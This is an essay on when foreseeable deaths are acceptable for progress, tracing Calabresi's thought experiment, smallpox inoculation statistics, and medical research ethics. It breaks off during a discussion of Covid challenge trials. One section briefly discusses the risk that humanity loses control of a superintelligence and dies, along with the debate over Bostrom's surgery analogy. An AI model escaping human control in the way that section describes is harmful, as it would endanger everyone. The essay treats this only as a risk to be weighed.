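# Accepting foreseeable deaths as the price of technological progress: medicine, public health, transport, energy and transformative AI

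## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Most technologies that improve life also kill some people. Vaccines cause rare fatal reactions, cars crash, and power stations pollute the air or, much more rarely, release radiation. The governments, companies and doctors who introduce these technologies can often predict roughly how many people will die, but not who. A foreseeable death here means one that a decision-maker can predict will result from a policy or product, though nobody intends it and the victim may be unknown. People have argued about when progress justifies accepting such deaths since the smallpox inoculation disputes of the 1720s, and in the 2020s the argument has extended to advanced artificial intelligence.

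### Calabresi's evil deity

Guido Calabresi, a scholar of accident law at Yale who later became a federal judge, used to pose a compact version of the problem to first-year students. Calabresi asked them to imagine that they were president, or in control of the legal system, and that an evil deity offered them a gift that would make life more pleasant. The gift could be anything they liked, however noble or greedy, except that it could not save lives (Calabresi later drops that restriction). In return, the deity would pick a thousand young men and women at random every year, and they would die horribly. Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* reprints a 1985 passage in which Calabresi reports that almost all the students refuse and find the question shocking. Calabresi then asks how the gift differs from the automobile, which kills some 55,000 people a year.

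Calabresi did not want to abolish cars. Hackney (2014), in *Guido Calabresi and the Construction of Contemporary American Legal Theory*, reads the deity as a way of exposing tragic choices: people avoid the thought that others die for their pleasures, although it happens all the time. The number of deaths doesn't explain the students' refusal, since cars kill 55 times as many people as the deity would. A student who refuses the gift but still drives needs some other difference between the two to justify this, and several of the obvious ones are weak.

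One proposed difference between driving and the deity's gift is that drivers share both the benefit and the risk. Keating (2005), in *Pricelessness and Life*, an essay addressed to Calabresi, treats driving as a classic case of an activity that normally benefits the people who take part in it. But the students could ask for a gift that everybody enjoys, and a random draw gives every young person the same chance of dying. Sparing the old is unfair, but a lottery over the whole population would fix that, and it is hard to believe that many students would then accept the gift. On real roads, pedestrians and small children also bear part of the risk without driving.

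*Covid-19, the Evil Genius, and How to Think about Societal Risks*, a post by a former student of Calabresi's on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, restates the death toll from cars as a risk to each person. People who imagine themselves as central planners will hardly agree to kill 50,000 people a year for convenience. In a country of 300 million, though, that toll gives each person about a 1-in-6,000 chance of dying in a given year, and people might well accept that chance in exchange for cars. But the same reframing also supports accepting the deity's gift. A thousand deaths among 300 million people gives each person a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying, one-fiftieth of the risk from cars, so anyone persuaded by the reframing to accept cars should find the gift even easier to accept.

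The blog post also makes the better point that drivers can cut their own risk by staying sober, slowing down or staying at home in an ice storm, while nobody can improve their odds with the deity. This difference is real but partial, because a careful driver can still be hit by a drunk one.

Nobody chooses the victims of car crashes, and the deity's random choice also singles out no one in advance. Before the draw, both the gift and the car threaten statistical lives, meaning that someone can predict deaths in a population but nobody knows whose they will be. An identified victim is a particular person who the decision-maker knows beforehand will die or suffer harm, like a miner trapped underground. Neither the students nor carmakers face an identified victim.

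The stronger contrast is that the deity gives the gift only in exchange for lives, whereas deaths on the road contribute nothing to the usefulness of driving. If a year went by without a single crash, drivers would have lost nothing. Philosophers call a death intended when someone aims at it, as a goal or as a means, and merely foreseen when someone expects it as a side effect. A rough test is to imagine that the victims miraculously survive and check whether the plan still works. The president who accepts the gift doesn't kill anyone personally but obtains it through killings that the deity intends, so the contrast with driving remains. People dispute how much it should matter, and those who judge acts purely by their results give it little weight or none.

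Keating also replies to Calabresi's wider claim that societies trade lives for convenience. Statisticians can predict how many accidents will happen but not which trips will cause them. Somebody who drives to the cinema never faces a choice between a film and a life, though it can look that way in hindsight. Thousands of such trips are indistinguishable beforehand, so Keating argues that people can sensibly evaluate only the practice of driving as a whole. The benefit of that practice is far from trivial, since life without a car in Los Angeles is a hardship. Keating thinks it is fair to put lives at significant risk only for something comparably valuable, and that being able to move about and lead a normal life can meet that standard. Keating puts the risk at about 1 in 6,500 a year for an American in 2000, or roughly 1 in 80 over a lifetime, and allows that this level of risk may well be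 too high.

This is a good answer for the driver but a weaker one for Calabresi's president, who is already deciding about a whole practice and knows how many people it will kill each year. Because the gift can be almost anything, the students could ask for something as valuable as the car, and the two cases would then no longer differ in value.

Road deaths can also be reduced, whereas the number of deaths the deity demands is fixed. People can therefore accept cars on the condition that engineers and governments keep making them safer, a condition nobody can attach to the gift. Keating thinks that relying on this difference alone sidesteps the challenge, because no realistic improvement will bring road deaths to zero. That seems right, because the possibility of improvement is a reason to reject a toll that nobody is trying to reduce, but it doesn't justify the deaths that remain.

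Finally, cars save lives as well as taking them. The former student raised this in class, and Calabresi told the students to assume it away. Keating quotes a passage about the tunnel under Mont Blanc that gives his reason. The tunnel's builders expected about one man to die for every kilometre. The tunnel may save more lives than that by reducing traffic deaths, but Calabresi denied that such savings come close to justifying most activities that cause accidents. Railways, for example, cross roads at ground level to save money. A technology that does save more people than it kills is very different from the original bargain, and this net saving is the main argument for vaccines. Even then, the total may not settle the matter. Hackney quotes Calabresi as refusing to count extra years for the very rich as a gain if they come from shortening the lives of the very poor.

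### Counting deaths and judging them

The blogger's two descriptions of road risk correspond to two standard measures. Individual risk is one person's yearly probability of dying from a given source, here 1 in 6,000. Expected deaths are that probability multiplied by the number of people exposed, which for 300 million people gives 50,000 a year. Economists then put a money value on each expected death avoided, as governments do when they plan roads.

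Neither figure shows whether people die separately or together, so regulators of dams, chemical plants and reactors also look at societal risk, the probability of a single event that kills many people at once. Suppose a dam above a town of 10,000 has a one-in-a-million chance each year of bursting and drowning the whole town. Each resident's individual risk is tiny, and expected deaths come to one every hundred years, but a burst would kill all 10,000 people at once.

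Moral theories differ over what to do with these numbers. Consequentialists judge an act by its results, and in the simplest version they add up everyone's gains and losses and choose the policy with the best expected total. Defenders of rights hold that each person has a claim not to be harmed, and that benefits to others do not automatically override it. They have to explain why driving is allowed when it might kill someone, a problem the philosopher Robert Nozick pressed in 1974. Contractualists hold that an act is right if it follows principles that no individual could reasonably reject, so they compare people's objections one by one instead of adding them up.

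For contractualists, much depends on when they measure a person's objection to a risk. An ex ante complaint reflects the person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, and an ex post complaint reflects the harm the person will in fact suffer. Keating notes that a risk can be to someone's advantage beforehand and still kill them, and that nobody should then describe them as better off. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating finds the disagreement within American law, where some rules require only precautions whose benefits exceed their costs and others require considerably more.

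### Two technologies with the same expected deaths

Two technologies can have the same expected number of deaths and the same risk to each individual and still differ in ways that matter. Suppose two inventions, A and B, would bring the same benefits to a world of eight billion people.

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Certain to kill 1,000 people at random | 1-in-8-million chance of killing everyone |
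| Expected deaths | 1,000 | 8 billion ÷ 8 million = 1,000 |
| Each person's risk | 1,000 ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 8 million | 1 in 8 million |
| Chance that nobody dies | None | 7,999,999 in 8 million |
| Survivors if the deaths occur | 7,999,999,000 | None |

A real technology of type A would probably work more like traffic, with each person running a separate 1-in-8-million risk. These risks are independent, meaning that one person's death does not make anyone else's more likely, so the total would almost always fall between about 900 and 1,100 rather than being exactly 1,000. B carries a correlated risk, which affects either all the exposed people or none of them.

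Someone who considers only expected deaths, or only their own survival, has no reason to prefer either technology. One reason to prefer B is that it will almost certainly hurt nobody, while A guarantees a thousand victims, each with the most serious kind of ex post complaint.

But with A, the dead leave behind children, friends, and institutions that carry on with the things they cared about. A parent might not worry about a 1-in-8-million risk of dying and still object strongly to the same risk of dying along with their children and everyone else, so a person's own chance of death doesn't measure everything they have at stake. The people who gain from A can also support the bereaved, although money does nothing for the dead themselves, as Keating says of attempts to make up for fatal accidents by redistributing wealth. After a disaster with B, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

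People can also learn from their mistakes with A. The example fixes the toll at 1,000, but when a real product kills people one at a time, investigators can study the early deaths, and the makers can redesign the product or withdraw it. Counting the deaths also shows whether the original estimate was right. Experience offers very little check on an estimate for B. If the true risk were 1 in 10,000 every year, instead of a single risk 800 times smaller, there would still be a 99% chance of a century passing without incident, and people would take that as evidence that the original estimate was right.

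The comparison also depends on whether people who have not been born count. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever is chosen, so it leaves out the generations that B might prevent. An impersonal view also counts lives whose existence depends on the choice. If 80 billion more people would otherwise live after the present generation, a 1-in-8-million chance of losing them adds 10,000 lives to B's expected loss, ten times the expected deaths among the living. A would also prevent some births, but humanity would continue. The figure of 80 billion is only an illustration, and a longer future would make the difference larger.

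### Transformative AI and the appeal to medicine

Cars and most medicines resemble A. Part of the dispute about AI is whether it resembles B, with a probability of disaster far above 1 in 8 million. Transformative AI means AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The most worrying form is superintelligence, AI far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work, because people might lose control of it and die as a result.

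Defenders of rapid AI development compare it to medical treatment because everyone now alive will die of something, and a superintelligence might find cures for disease and ageing. They emphasise the cost of delay, meaning the deaths and other losses that occur because a beneficial technology arrives later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Most people would agree that a dying patient can reasonably choose a dangerous operation.

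Critics point to medicine's safeguards. A surgeon needs informed consent, meaning that the patient understands the risk and freely agrees to it, whereas someone who refused the gamble on superintelligence would be exposed to it anyway. Doctors also try new treatments on a few people first and stop if too many of them die. Bostrom's analysis is explicitly person-affecting, and the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds its focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of a writer whose earlier work did so much to draw attention to the far future. The surgical comparison is weakest where the far future is concerned, because a patient who dies on the operating table leaves everyone else alive, including the surgeons, who might do better next time.

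## Smallpox inoculation and the first calculation of an acceptable risk, 1721 to the 1760s

Unlike surgery on the sick, smallpox inoculation put healthy people at risk, many of them children. The inoculator took matter from a smallpox sore and put it into the skin of someone who had never had the disease. This usually caused a mild case followed by lifelong immunity, but sometimes it killed. People in China and India had long practised inoculation, and it reached England and Boston in 1721. Refusing it was also risky, because smallpox killed about one in thirteen of all people born, and most adults who had grown up in a city had already had it.

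### Boston in 1721

The Boston minister Cotton Mather learned of inoculation from Onesimus, an African man whom he enslaved, and from reports about Turkey. When a ship brought smallpox in April 1721, Mather urged the town's physicians to try it, and Zabdiel Boylston did. American Heritage's *1721 Two Hundred Seventy-five Years Ago* recounts that Boylston began on 26 June with his own son and two enslaved people, none of whom could easily have refused. All three recovered. Boylston later published his results in London, and the James Lind Library's *Zabdiel Boylston's evaluation of inoculation against smallpox* gives the totals for the epidemic:

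| | Died | Survived | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural smallpox | 844 | 4,915 | 14.7% |
| Inoculated smallpox | 6 | 276 | 2.1% |

Natural smallpox was thus about seven times as deadly, but people were not assigned to the two groups at random, and those who chose inoculation may have been younger, healthier or richer than the rest. The table also includes only people who had smallpox, whether naturally or by inoculation, while a healthy person considering inoculation might never catch it. On these figures, inoculation lowered the risk of death only for someone with more than about a 1-in-7 chance of catching the disease. In an epidemic of nearly 6,000 cases, most people without immunity probably faced a higher chance than that.

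Inoculated people could also infect others. William Douglass, a Boston doctor, blamed them for the speed of the 1721 epidemic, and *On the Contagion of Inoculated Small-Pox* (1811) defends the charge by comparing that epidemic with the outbreak nineteen years earlier. The earlier outbreak killed fewer than 400 people, 80 of them in its worst month, whereas Research History reports 411 deaths in October 1721 alone. The comparison is weak evidence because smallpox was already widespread before Boylston began inoculating, and his patients made up less than 5% of all cases.

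Boston's epidemic of 1752 gives the charge more support. According to US Deadly Events' *1752 — Early in year through at least Summer, Small-Pox Epidemic, Boston, MA*, smallpox killed only five people from January to March. Doctors then inoculated perhaps 1,200 people, and deaths rose to 119 in April and 205 in May. Benjamin Franklin wrote that the inoculated had spread the infection faster "among those who did not chuse Inoculation". Anyone who died after catching smallpox from an inoculated neighbour would count as a victim of natural smallpox, so such deaths would make inoculation look safer by comparison.

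### Bernoulli's calculation

In 1754 the French scientist Charles-Marie de La Condamine argued that people should decide about inoculation by comparing risks. Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician with a medical degree, did the comparison properly in 1760. In *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (republished in English with a commentary by Sally Blower in 2004), he asked what would happen if humanity could be freed from smallpox "at the price of a certain number of victims".

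Bernoulli started from a life table, which lists how many of a group of newborns are still alive at each birthday. The astronomer Edmond Halley had compiled the table from records in Breslau, and Bernoulli set the size of the group at 1,300. He assumed that anyone who had not yet had smallpox had a 1-in-8 chance of catching it each year, that it killed 1 in 8 of those who caught it, and that survivors never caught it again. He kept the first two numbers constant because he had no good data on how they varied with age. Together they imply that smallpox caused about one death in thirteen, which matched the lists of deaths from several European cities.

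If *a* people are alive at age *x*, the model gives the number *s* who have never had smallpox as

*s* = 8*a* ÷ (7e^(*x*/8) + 1), where e is about 2.718.

At birth *x* is zero, and *s* equals *a* because nobody has had the disease yet. The exponential term grows with age, so the uninfected share shrinks.

For the third year of life, for example, Bernoulli started from Halley's table, which has 855 children alive at their second birthday and 798 at their third, so 57 die in between. His formula gives 685 children who have never had smallpox at the start of the year and 571 at the end, an average of 628. One-eighth of these, about 78, catch smallpox during the year, and one-eighth of those who catch it, just under ten, die. Other diseases therefore kill about 47 of the 57.

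Bernoulli then repeated the calculation for the same year as if smallpox did not exist. With no earlier smallpox deaths, 881.7 children would reach their second birthday. Other diseases would kill the same proportion as before, 47 out of every 855, or about 48.4 children. That would leave 833.3 alive at their third birthday, 35 more than in the real world.

He repeated this for each year up to age 25 and used a simple ratio for later ages. Altogether the 1,300 people would live 34,605 years with smallpox and 38,706 without it. Dividing by 1,300 gives an average life of 26 years 7 months with smallpox and 29 years 9 months without.

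Inoculation at birth would give people this longer life but kill some of them immediately. Bernoulli took a risk of 1 in 200 as the worst case, and it shortened the average life by less than two months. The gain disappears at the risk *r* for which

38,706 × (1 − *r*) = 34,605,

so *r* is about 10.6%. By this measure, which Bostrom's calculation about superintelligence shares, inoculating newborns was worthwhile at any lower risk. Boylston's death rate of 2.1% was four times Bernoulli's worst case but only a fifth of the break-even figure.

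Bernoulli even doubted that inoculation carried any risk. In *Reflexions sur les avantages de l'inoculation* (1760), an article for general readers, he noted that about 1 in 661 four-year-olds would die in any given fortnight anyway, while a London hospital had lost 1 in 593 of the people it inoculated. Some of those patients would have died without the operation, but the two figures don't show how many because, as he admitted, the hospital's patients were of all ages.

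Bernoulli's memoir also argued that society would benefit even if inoculation killed 10.6% of newborns. There would be fewer children up to the age of about 15 but more adults afterwards, 576 instead of 565 at age 25, and "the loss would fall solely on children useless to the State". Here he no longer just counted years of life, but gave those of working adults more weight than those of infants.

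### D'Alembert's objections

Jean d'Alembert, a mathematician and an editor of the French *Encyclopédie*, attacked the memoir at the Paris Academy of Sciences in November 1760. He too favoured inoculation, as *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation* (Gosztonyi, 2021) points out, but he denied that a calculation could settle the matter.

One of d'Alembert's objections concerned the timing of the risk and the benefit. Suppose that inoculation has a 1-in-200 chance of killing someone who expects to live another 30 years, and otherwise adds four years to his life. The expected loss is 30 ÷ 200 = 0.15 years, or about eight weeks, which looks small beside four years. But he risks dying within a month, and the extra years come at the end of his life, when he may be too infirm to enjoy them. In a note to *On the Duration of Life*, d'Alembert wrote that people could only guess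 how much to adjust the risk and the benefit for this difference in timing. *Faith Believes, Hope Expects* (2024), a study of the mathematics of chance, reports that Condorcet and Laplace, who both worked on probability, saw merit in his argument.

But the adjustment would have to be enormous to make four later years worth less than eight weeks now. As Gosztonyi notes, D'Alembert also seems to have forgotten that the gain is an average. Most people in Bernoulli's model gain nothing from the end of smallpox, while the hundred or so in every 1,300 who would have died of it gain about 40 years each. Half of these deaths come before the age of four and a half, so a baby who isn't inoculated also faces danger soon. D'Alembert's objection is stronger for an adult of 30 who has not yet had smallpox.

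D'Alembert made a better case with an imaginary lottery that kills half the entrants at once and lets the rest live another 100 years. Entrants would live 50 more years on average, longer than most people could otherwise expect, but he thought nobody would enter. This is a good reason not to choose by average lifespan alone, though someone could refuse an even chance of immediate death and still sensibly accept a 1 in 200 chance.

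D'Alembert went further in *Extracts of Letters on the Calculus of Probabilities* (1768), calling certainty and probability incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure both. He denied that an even chance of 1,000 écus was worth the same as a 1-in-2,000 chance of a million, although each pays 500 on average. His attack on probability theory itself was weak. He put the chance of at least one head in two coin tosses at 2/3 instead of 3/4, according to Royal Holloway's *Jean Le Rond d'Alembert on Probability and Statistics*. But people can prefer the safer bet without accepting his mathematics. Bernoulli himself had argued in 1738 that gamblers should value winnings by their usefulness, which depends on how much the gambler already has. In the smallpox memoir he asked whether all years of life were equally valuable, then counted them equally when he calculated the average.

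D'Alembert, quoted in Fressoz (2025), *Variole, retour sur 2 siècles d'inoculation et de vaccination*, imagined a world where smallpox is the only fatal disease and kills people evenly up to the age of 100, so that the average life is 50 years. Inoculation kills one baby in five but guarantees that the other four reach 100, which raises the average to 80. The state gains, but d'Alembert doubted that any citizen would be brave or reckless enough to take the risk. Each baby's expected lifespan also rises by 30 years, so the state and the citizen disagree only if the citizen cares about something besides that average, such as avoiding an early death. The state can offset early deaths against other people's long lives, which a citizen can't do.

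The estimated benefit of inoculation also depends on which average is used. The naturalist Buffon had put the typical life of a newborn at eight years, which Bernoulli thought was a misprint. D'Alembert explained that Buffon was reporting the age by which half of newborns had died, which was low because so many died in infancy. By that measure, ending smallpox in Bernoulli's model raises the typical lifespan from 11 years 5 months to 24 years 3 months, a gain of almost 13 years, compared with three years when the mean is used. Both measures favour inoculation, but they give parents very different estimates of what a child stands to gain.

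### Parents and foundlings

Most candidates for inoculation were too young to choose. Bernoulli held that a father's interest in his children and a prince's interest in his subjects both favoured inoculation. According to Gosztonyi, d'Alembert replied that favourable statistics would not console a father whose decision to inoculate had killed his son. A father whose uninoculated son died of smallpox could at least attribute the death to God or nature.

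Refusing inoculation was also a decision about the child's life. *The prevention and eradication of smallpox*, a commentary on an eighteenth-century account of inoculation, reprints Voltaire's remark that other Europeans thought the English mad for giving their children smallpox, while the English thought the others unnatural for leaving theirs to die of it. Benjamin Colman, a Boston minister, had defended inoculation in 1721. Fressoz quotes his answer to people who feared that dying of inoculation would make them guilty of their own deaths. Colman replied that they would die using the likeliest means they knew to save themselves. His argument works well for an adult, but a child who dies of inoculation has not accepted the risk.

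Bernoulli proposed to win over the public by inoculating orphans and abandoned children in a public hospital, unless there was a medical reason not to, and publishing the results every year. He foresaw that fear might stop some poor mothers from leaving their babies there. The plan would have produced much better evidence than Boston's figures, but the children had few people to object on their behalf, and Bernoulli didn't ask who could consent for them.

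### Bernoulli's reply and the limits of a better model

Bernoulli was furious that d'Alembert had published his criticism in 1761, five years before the memoir appeared in print. *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited* (Dietz and Heesterbeek, 2002) prints a letter of 1768 in which Bernoulli calls the objections "all equally ridiculous" and says that he has stopped reading d'Alembert. In 1765 he had added to the memoir a technical answer, which did not address the objections about time, the state or the father. D'Alembert had estimated that at most a quarter of living people had never had smallpox, and Bernoulli used his model to put the figure at 2/13, or about 15%.

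In his popular article, Bernoulli had already addressed a related complaint, that inoculation is useless to people who would never catch smallpox. He replied that it is just as useless to most people who do catch it, since about six in seven would survive anyway. Nobody can identify either group beforehand, so everyone has to decide using the same odds. Yet he conceded that exposing those who would never fall ill to even a tiny risk of death would be "tyrannical & impious", and he avoided this objection only by treating the risk as practically nil.

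D'Alembert was right that the chances of catching smallpox and dying of it vary with age, and better data can account for this. Dietz and Heesterbeek use later records from The Hague and Verona to estimate that the risk of infection peaked at around age seven and that the disease was least deadly at around 15. They also credit d'Alembert with a method for removing a cause of death from a life table. It needs only the number of deaths from that cause at each age, and it works for diseases that aren't infectious.

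A better model can also include contagion. Bernoulli considered it and, according to Blower, estimated that natural smallpox spread 32 times as much infection as universal inoculation would. He assumed that inoculated cases were much milder and less contagious, but French courts were worried enough about contagion to ban inoculation in towns in the 1760s. Dietz and Heesterbeek calculate that smallpox would die out once about 80% of people were immune, provided that inoculated people infected nobody. A family would then do best if everyone else took the risk. D'Alembert's imaginary world leaves out this conflict between private and public interest.

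A model's user can also discount later years at any rate, but the model provides no basis for choosing one. More data can't establish whether a state may sacrifice infants to gain workers, or whether a parent bears more guilt for a death from inoculation than for one that results from not inoculating. According to Sheynin's *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018), d'Alembert wanted the families of people killed by inoculation to receive compensation or memorial medals.

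In 1798 the English doctor Edward Jenner published a far safer method, later called vaccination, which infected people with the related disease cowpox. Fressoz quotes a French government committee's 1803 declaration that vaccination was always harmless in itself and had never killed anyone. If vaccination killed no one, the state could promote it without answering d'Alembert. But doctors took vaccine matter from one child's arm to use on the next, and over the following decades they had to admit that this could pass on syphilis. D'Alembert's questions remain open because modern vaccines still cause rare injuries.

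## Experiments on patients and volunteers since 1947

Bernoulli's plan to try inoculation on abandoned children would break the first rule of modern research ethics, that people must agree to take part. American judges set out this rule at Nuremberg in August 1947, at the end of a trial over medical experiments on concentration camp prisoners. According to *Evolution of informed consent in research*, 20 of the 23 defendants were physicians, and the charges included torture and murder. The court convicted 16 and sentenced seven of them to hang, according to *Nuremberg Code Establishes the Principle of Informed Consent*.

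### The Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki

The verdict included ten principles for experiments on people, now known as *The Nuremberg Code* (1949). The first makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential". People must be legally able to consent, be free from force and deceit, and know enough about the hazards to make a real decision. Later principles allow them to leave the experiment if they feel unable to continue, and require the scientist in charge to be ready to stop it if injury or death becomes likely.

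The Code also limits risk even when every subject has consented. The risk must never exceed what the humanitarian importance of the problem justifies, and the fifth principle rules out an experiment if there is reason beforehand to believe that "death or disabling injury will occur". The judges added that this applied "except, perhaps," when the doctors running the experiment also serve as subjects.

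This exception seems to have had more to do with winning the trial than with ethics. In *Self experimentation and the Nuremberg Code*, Annas (2010) explains that the prosecution feared the Nazi doctors would point to American military research that had knowingly risked people's lives, above all Walter Reed's yellow fever experiments of 1900. Jesse Lazear, one of Reed's researchers, died after experimenting on himself. Annas thinks the judges should have left the exception out. Doctors who join an experiment show that they consider the risk worth taking, but they may be wrong or unusually reckless, and their participation doesn't reduce the danger to the other subjects.

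The Nuremberg judges meant the Code's principles to apply beyond the case before them, according to *The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial. A reappraisal* (1996), but no country ever adopted the Code as law. Its rule on consent entered international law through the UN's 1966 covenant on civil and political rights. *Back to WHAT?*, a paper on research ethics in pandemics, recounts that the drafters considered allowing compulsory measures "in the interest of community health" and rejected the idea because governments might abuse it. The covenant allows no exception to the consent rule, even in a public emergency.

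Most doctors today look for guidance to the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association first adopted in 1964 and last revised in 2024. It permits research only if the importance of the objective outweighs the risks and burdens to participants, and the search for knowledge may never take precedence over their rights and interests. Researchers who find that the risks outweigh the potential benefits must consider whether to change the study or stop it at once. A legal representative may decide for people who can't consent, under strict conditions. The Declaration has no equivalent of the fifth Nuremberg principle, so it doesn't explicitly forbid an experiment that researchers expect to kill someone. It relies on ethics committees to weigh the risk, and it makes no exception for doctors who experiment on themselves.

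### Equipoise

Most medical research involves patients who need treatment anyway. In a randomised trial, chance decides which treatment each patient gets, and the researchers compare the results. Suppose 5,000 heart attack patients get drug A and another 5,000 get drug B, and the death rates are 10% on A and 8% on B. About 500 patients will die in the first group and 400 in the second. Before the trial, the researchers can foresee that one group will probably do worse, but they don't know which.

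The usual justification is equipoise, meaning uncertainty among experts about which of two treatments is better. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, revised the idea because the older version made trials nearly impossible. That version, which he called theoretical equipoise, requires the evidence for the two treatments to balance exactly, so a hunch or the first few results could upset it. Freedman proposed clinical equipoise, which requires that expert doctors disagree, or soon will, about the preferred treatment, and that the trial be capable of settling their disagreement. A researcher who favours one treatment, and would want it for a sick relative, may still run the trial if competent colleagues favour the other.

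Equipoise means nobody has a strong ex ante complaint. Entering the trial doesn't make a patient's prospects worse than ordinary treatment would, since an equally competent doctor might have prescribed either drug. The 100 extra people who die on drug A do have an ex post complaint, but without the trial, doctors might have kept prescribing A to far more people.

*Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?* (Hey, London and colleagues, 2017) presents both sides of a debate over whether this protection is needed. Its defenders point to aprotinin, a drug for reducing bleeding during surgery. A review found 64 trials of it, but the estimate of its effect had settled after the first 12, so the other 52 exposed thousands of patients to inferior care while adding little knowledge. Annette Rid and Franklin Miller, who argue against equipoise, reply that research isn't the same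 as treatment. Ethics committees already allow procedures that don't benefit the patient, such as threading a tube into the heart only to take a measurement. Rid and Miller see no reason to forbid a placebo, a dummy treatment, if withholding the real one for a short time is no more dangerous.

They have found a real inconsistency. They would instead require a study to be valuable, reduce risks where possible, and stay within absolute limits on risk. Those limits matter even more for healthy volunteers, because they can't hope for a cure and so equipoise does little to protect them.

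### Staged trials and stopping rules

A new drug usually goes first to a few people at a low dose. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers received TGN1412, an antibody intended for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases, at one five-hundredth of a dose that had seemed safe in animals. Within minutes their immune systems began to overreact, and all six suffered life-threatening organ failure but survived. Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, notes that the researchers had warned of this kind of reaction in their own documents. Waiting to see how the first person reacted would have spared the other five, but the researchers dosed the volunteers in quick succession and gave the sixth the drug when the first was already ill.

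The European Medicines Agency now recommends that kind of pause. Under its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, researchers should normally give one person the active drug and watch for reactions before treating the rest of the group. They should then review the whole group's results before raising the dose. Stopping rules for healthy volunteers should halt dosing after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after severe but less serious reactions in two people in the same group.

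EMA revised its guideline after another disaster, a French trial in January 2016 that left one volunteer dead and five others in hospital (Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, 2016). Grieve, Senn and other statisticians found that the problems included the interval between doses and the stopping rules, both of which a Royal Statistical Society group had addressed after TGN1412. EMA counted only these two severe incidents among the 305,000 people who had taken part in early-stage trials in the European Union since 2005 (*Improving safety of first-in-human clinical trials*, 2016).

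Stopping rules work poorly when the harm is slow to appear. Attarwala describes fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that seemed safe in animals at a hundred times the human dose. A pilot study of 43 patients, lasting up to four weeks, initially showed no liver damage. In the thirteenth week of the next trial, one patient's liver suddenly began to fail, and the researchers promptly took everyone off the drug. Seven more patients still developed severe liver damage from the doses they had already taken. Five of them died, and the other two survived only because of transplants.

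Larger trials often have a data monitoring committee, a group independent of the trial's sponsor that examines the results as they come in. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) strongly recommends one when participants risk death or serious illness. FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains that committees usually need less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. FDA requires a committee only for certain emergency trials in which researchers don't have to obtain everyone's consent. This exception makes the rule on consent less absolute in practice than the Code and the covenant suggest.

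Deciding when to stop a trial is difficult because early results are unreliable. In the heart attack trial, after the first 1,000 patients there might be 50 deaths on A and 40 on B. If the drugs were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. Stopping there may protect the remaining participants, but it leaves other doctors unconvinced and their patients at risk. Freedman would stop once no open-minded doctor who knew the results could still prefer A, even if that came early. He also denied that handing the interim results to a committee relieves the trial's doctors of responsibility. He compared doctors who agree not to see those results to a doctor who fails to phone the laboratory for a patient's test results.

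### The first heart transplants

Surgeons transplanted the first human hearts without any of these safeguards. In December 1967, Christiaan Barnard operated on Louis Washkansky, a 54-year-old with advanced heart failure, in Cape Town. *Heart Transplant* reports that Washkansky died on the eighteenth day of pneumonia and acute rejection, in which the immune system attacks the new organ. Three days after Barnard's operation, Adrian Kantrowitz transplanted a heart into a 17-day-old baby in Brooklyn, who died within hours.

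Surgeons around the world followed, and most of their patients died too. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *50 Years of Heart Transplants* counts 104 operations in 1968 and 10 survivors. Time's *Transplants*, written for the first anniversary, gives a higher survival rate, with almost exactly half of 93 recipients still living, but some had received their hearts only recently, and reports of another death were arriving almost daily. The Montreal Heart Institute suspended its programme in January 1969, according to Fox and Swazey's *Heart Transplant Moratorium*, and surgeons worldwide performed only 18 heart transplants in 1970.

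A few centres continued, and *History of Heart Transplantation* credits most of the important advances of the 1970s to Stanford. In *Cardiac transplantation in man. Review of first three years' experience*, Clark, Schroeder and colleagues followed Stanford's first 29 patients and estimated that 37% survived for a year and 30% for two. They also found that the best candidates were younger patients whose severe heart trouble was recent. Doctors learned to detect rejection from tiny samples of heart muscle and gained better drugs to suppress it, including cyclosporine, which Stanford began using for heart transplants in 1980. One-year survival there had already risen from 22% for patients in 1968 to 62% for those in 1974. Science News' *50 years ago, a pessimistic view for heart transplants* (2018) reports that by 2018 more than half of recipients were living for ten years.

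Whether the first heart transplant patients were treated or used depends partly on how long they would otherwise have lived. The cardiologist James Young, in a discussion published by MDedge, said that he would not have run a randomised trial at the time because the patients were nearly dead and nothing else could help them. If he was right, most of them had little to lose from the operation, and some gained a great deal. Philip Blaiberg, a dentist and another of Barnard's patients, lived for 594 days with his new heart. Christianity Today's *Philip Blaiberg* called those days an "experiment", but he also benefited as a patient. Without a comparison group, though, nobody can say how many recipients would have lived longer without the operation.

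Later progress is a weaker defence of the deaths of 1968. The operation was already feasible. The main obstacle was rejection, which doctors came to understand by following patients closely and studying what went wrong, so a surgeon who gave up after a few transplants contributed much less. The halt worked as an informal stopping rule, but came only after about a hundred operations. The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki still lets doctors try an unproven treatment on a patient when approved options are inadequate and joining a trial isn't possible, but says that researchers should then study whether it is safe and effective.

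### Infecting volunteers with Covid-19

In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers, whereas Washkansky was already dying when Barnard operated. In March 2020 Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed such trials to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. An ordinary vaccine trial may need tens of thousands of people, because researchers have to wait for enough of them to catch the disease. Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith suggested giving a much smaller group either a vaccine or a placebo and then exposing everyone to the virus. The volunteers would be healthy young adults who already faced a high risk of infection, and they would get close monitoring and the best available care.

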